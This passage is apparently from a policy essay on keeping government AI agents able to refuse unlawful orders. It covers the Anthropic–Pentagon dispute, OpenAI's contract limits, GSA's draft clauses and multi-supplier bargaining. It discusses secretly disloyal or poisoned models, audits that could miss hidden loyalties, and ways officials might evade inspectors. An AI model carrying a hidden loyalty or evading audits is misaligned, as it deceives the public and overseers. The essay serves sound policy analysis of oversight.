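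Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In December the company made Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, available to US government customers on Amazon's cloud. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that only public-sector security teams that had passed Anthropic's vetting could use it, and that people who knew the systems still had to approve repairs. A supplier can therefore decide which officials get a model, as long as the government wants it enough to accept that condition.

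Neither court questioned the government's right to buy from another company. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even a complete victory would protect Anthropic only from punishment, and the Pentagon could still use a model without Anthropic's limits.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

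In a statement of principles on 8 July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or "high-stakes automated decisions" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These limits sound at least as broad as the two the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

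It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted them. Lin's finding that the government wanted to punish public criticism would explain it, since OpenAI had not quarrelled with the department in the press. The contracts may also leave the Pentagon to decide which uses count as "mass" surveillance or a "high-stakes" decision, which would make the limits much easier for it to accept. OpenAI said that the role of companies like itself was "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

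The ban on high-stakes automated decisions would seem to cover an AI agent that stops 4,000 people's income without human review. But OpenAI was describing its defence contracts, and a benefits agency's contract might have no such limit. The agency could also have an official approve all 4,000 cases with one click and argue that the decision was not automated.

### The civilian procurement clause

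Many federal agencies buy technology through contracts arranged by the General Services Administration (GSA). In March 2026, GSA proposed a rule for these contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the proposal, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers would not have to retrain a model or change its weights.

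A supplier could have partly complied by switching off its filters and dropping its usage limits. Refusals that came from training would have been harder to remove, because the draft forbade them but did not require the supplier to make the change most likely to remove them. The agency and the supplier might also have disagreed about whether a tendency learned in training was a "discretionary policy".

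Other parts of the March draft would have made misuse harder for outsiders to detect. A supplier's staff could view government data only when strictly necessary, which would protect citizens' privacy but also hide the agency's actions. The government would own any customised model, and the supplier would have to keep it confidential, so independent researchers could not test it.

GSA replaced the draft on 17 June after strong criticism from industry. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two versions.

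| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The system must not refuse because of the supplier's discretionary policies | No such rule |
| Permitted use | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and work defined in the contract, using commercially available features |
| Political neutrality | The supplier must make "commercial efforts" to ensure it | The supplier must ensure it |
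| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must make the most use they can of American models, with room for some foreign components |
| Changes that weaken safety | The supplier must tell the government within seven days | Much the same |

Under the June draft, an agency would generally get the commercial product with its refusals intact. But Pullin and colleagues warned that the stricter neutrality rule could cause trouble for models with built-in safety policies. The rule forbids suppliers from manipulating a model's answers in favour of "ideological dogma", and a minister might well call it ideological if a model declined to compile a list of the minister's critics. An agency can run its own tests at any time without disclosing them beforehand, and a supplier that fails to comply may lose its contract and pay part of the cost of removing the system.

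GSA accepted comments on the June draft until 3 August 2026. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the clause to existing contracts in its next mass update. They also advised suppliers to keep a record of government requests that their models declined, as evidence in case of a dispute. If published, these records could also help researchers.

The March draft would also have let the White House change its requirements for a model during a contract. Suppliers would have had to make commercial efforts to follow new AI directives from the president's budget office whenever the government asked. A president could have used such a directive to demand different behaviour from a model without a new law or contract.

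### Buying from several companies

Forethought advises buying AI from several providers, mainly to guard against secretly disloyal models. This would also prevent any one company from using a government's dependence on its AI to force concessions. It would do much less to keep AI able to refuse orders, because the government chooses which companies to buy from.

Suppose five companies could supply an administrative agent, and the government wants a contract term that would let it misuse the agent. Each company has an invented 80% chance of refusing the term, and they decide independently:

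```
chance that all five refuse      = 0.8^5     = about 33%
chance that at least one accepts = 1 - 0.8^5 = about 67%
```

With a single supplier, the government would get its way only 20% of the time. Hegseth used the bargaining power that comes from having several suppliers when he told Amodei about his many others. The GSA's March draft would have made switching even easier by requiring suppliers to use open data formats and let agencies export everything they had stored. Those are good rules for avoiding dependence on one company, but they also help the government replace a model that refuses.

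Companies could keep a limit on what their AI will do if they all insisted on it. Some of their employees might help. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity. But companies compete for government contracts, and one that agrees to drop the limit could gain the business of all the others.

If a law required two companies' models to agree before a bulk suspension, someone outside the agency would have to choose at least one of the models. Otherwise, the agency could pick two that rarely refuse.

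### Publishing what the model should refuse

A specification describes how a model is supposed to behave. Anthropic publishes one for Claude and calls it a constitution. A published specification for a government agent might say that the agent must not stop any payment protected by a court order. If the next edition left that sentence out, journalists and legislators could ask why.

The specification would need to cover the version that the agency runs. A company could publish strict rules for its commercial model while the government used a customised version that refused fewer requests. The company could partly address this by publishing a list of the differences. It might have to keep secret how a military model handles classified targets, but it would rarely have such a reason to withhold the rules for a pension agency's model.

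A supplier also needs to notify someone other than the customer of a change, because the official who receives its notice under GSA's drafts may work for the agency that asked for the change.

A company can publish a specification and still fail to train the model to follow it, so independent testers would need access to the government version of the model. Publishing a specification also doesn't ensure that agents will refuse an order. If a government published one that told its agents to defer to the agency's lawyers, voters would know about the rule, but the agents would still suspend the payments.

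### Auditing for hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has secretly trained it to serve a person or group other than the one it appears to serve. Auditors could look for one by giving the model pairs of tasks that differ only in who benefits. For example, they could ask it to investigate the same suspicious payment twice, once with a minister's friend as the recipient and once with a stranger. They could also inspect the training data, but both methods might miss a loyalty that the model acts on only in rare circumstances.

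Such audits would address the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might poison a future model. Lin noted that the government's record included no discussion of why its existing tests would fail to find hidden biases. Audits would also protect a new president from a model secretly loyal to the previous one, and citizens from a company that wanted to influence the government.

An AI model that openly obeys the current president would pass an audit for hidden loyalties, because it has none. The audit protects people from that model only if auditors also check how it responds to illegal orders. An agency that runs the audit itself could use the results to find the models that refuse least, so the auditors would need to answer to someone outside the agency. They would also have to repeat their tests whenever the agency changed the model's instructions.

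### Putting the refusal rules in law

A statute could apply to every supplier, so the government couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers. It could also cover open-weight models if Congress regulated how agencies act as well as what they buy. For example, it might forbid agencies to use an AI agent for bulk suspensions unless the agent checks for court orders and stops when it finds one.

A statute would also answer the Pentagon's main complaint against Anthropic. Michael objected to terms that constrained the department "beyond what is in the law". If the limit were in the law, "any lawful use" would be subject to it, and a supplier that built that limit into a model would be following Congress's decision instead of its own. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast.

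A ban on "improper" suspensions would let the agency decide what is improper. A rule about court orders would not protect people who had not yet been to court. The president could also veto the bill, and a later Congress could pass a law requiring AI agents to obey.

The executive branch would still run the systems, so an official could show inspectors an agent that follows the rules and send the doubtful order through another. To detect this, an inspector would need a list of every account that can change the payment job.
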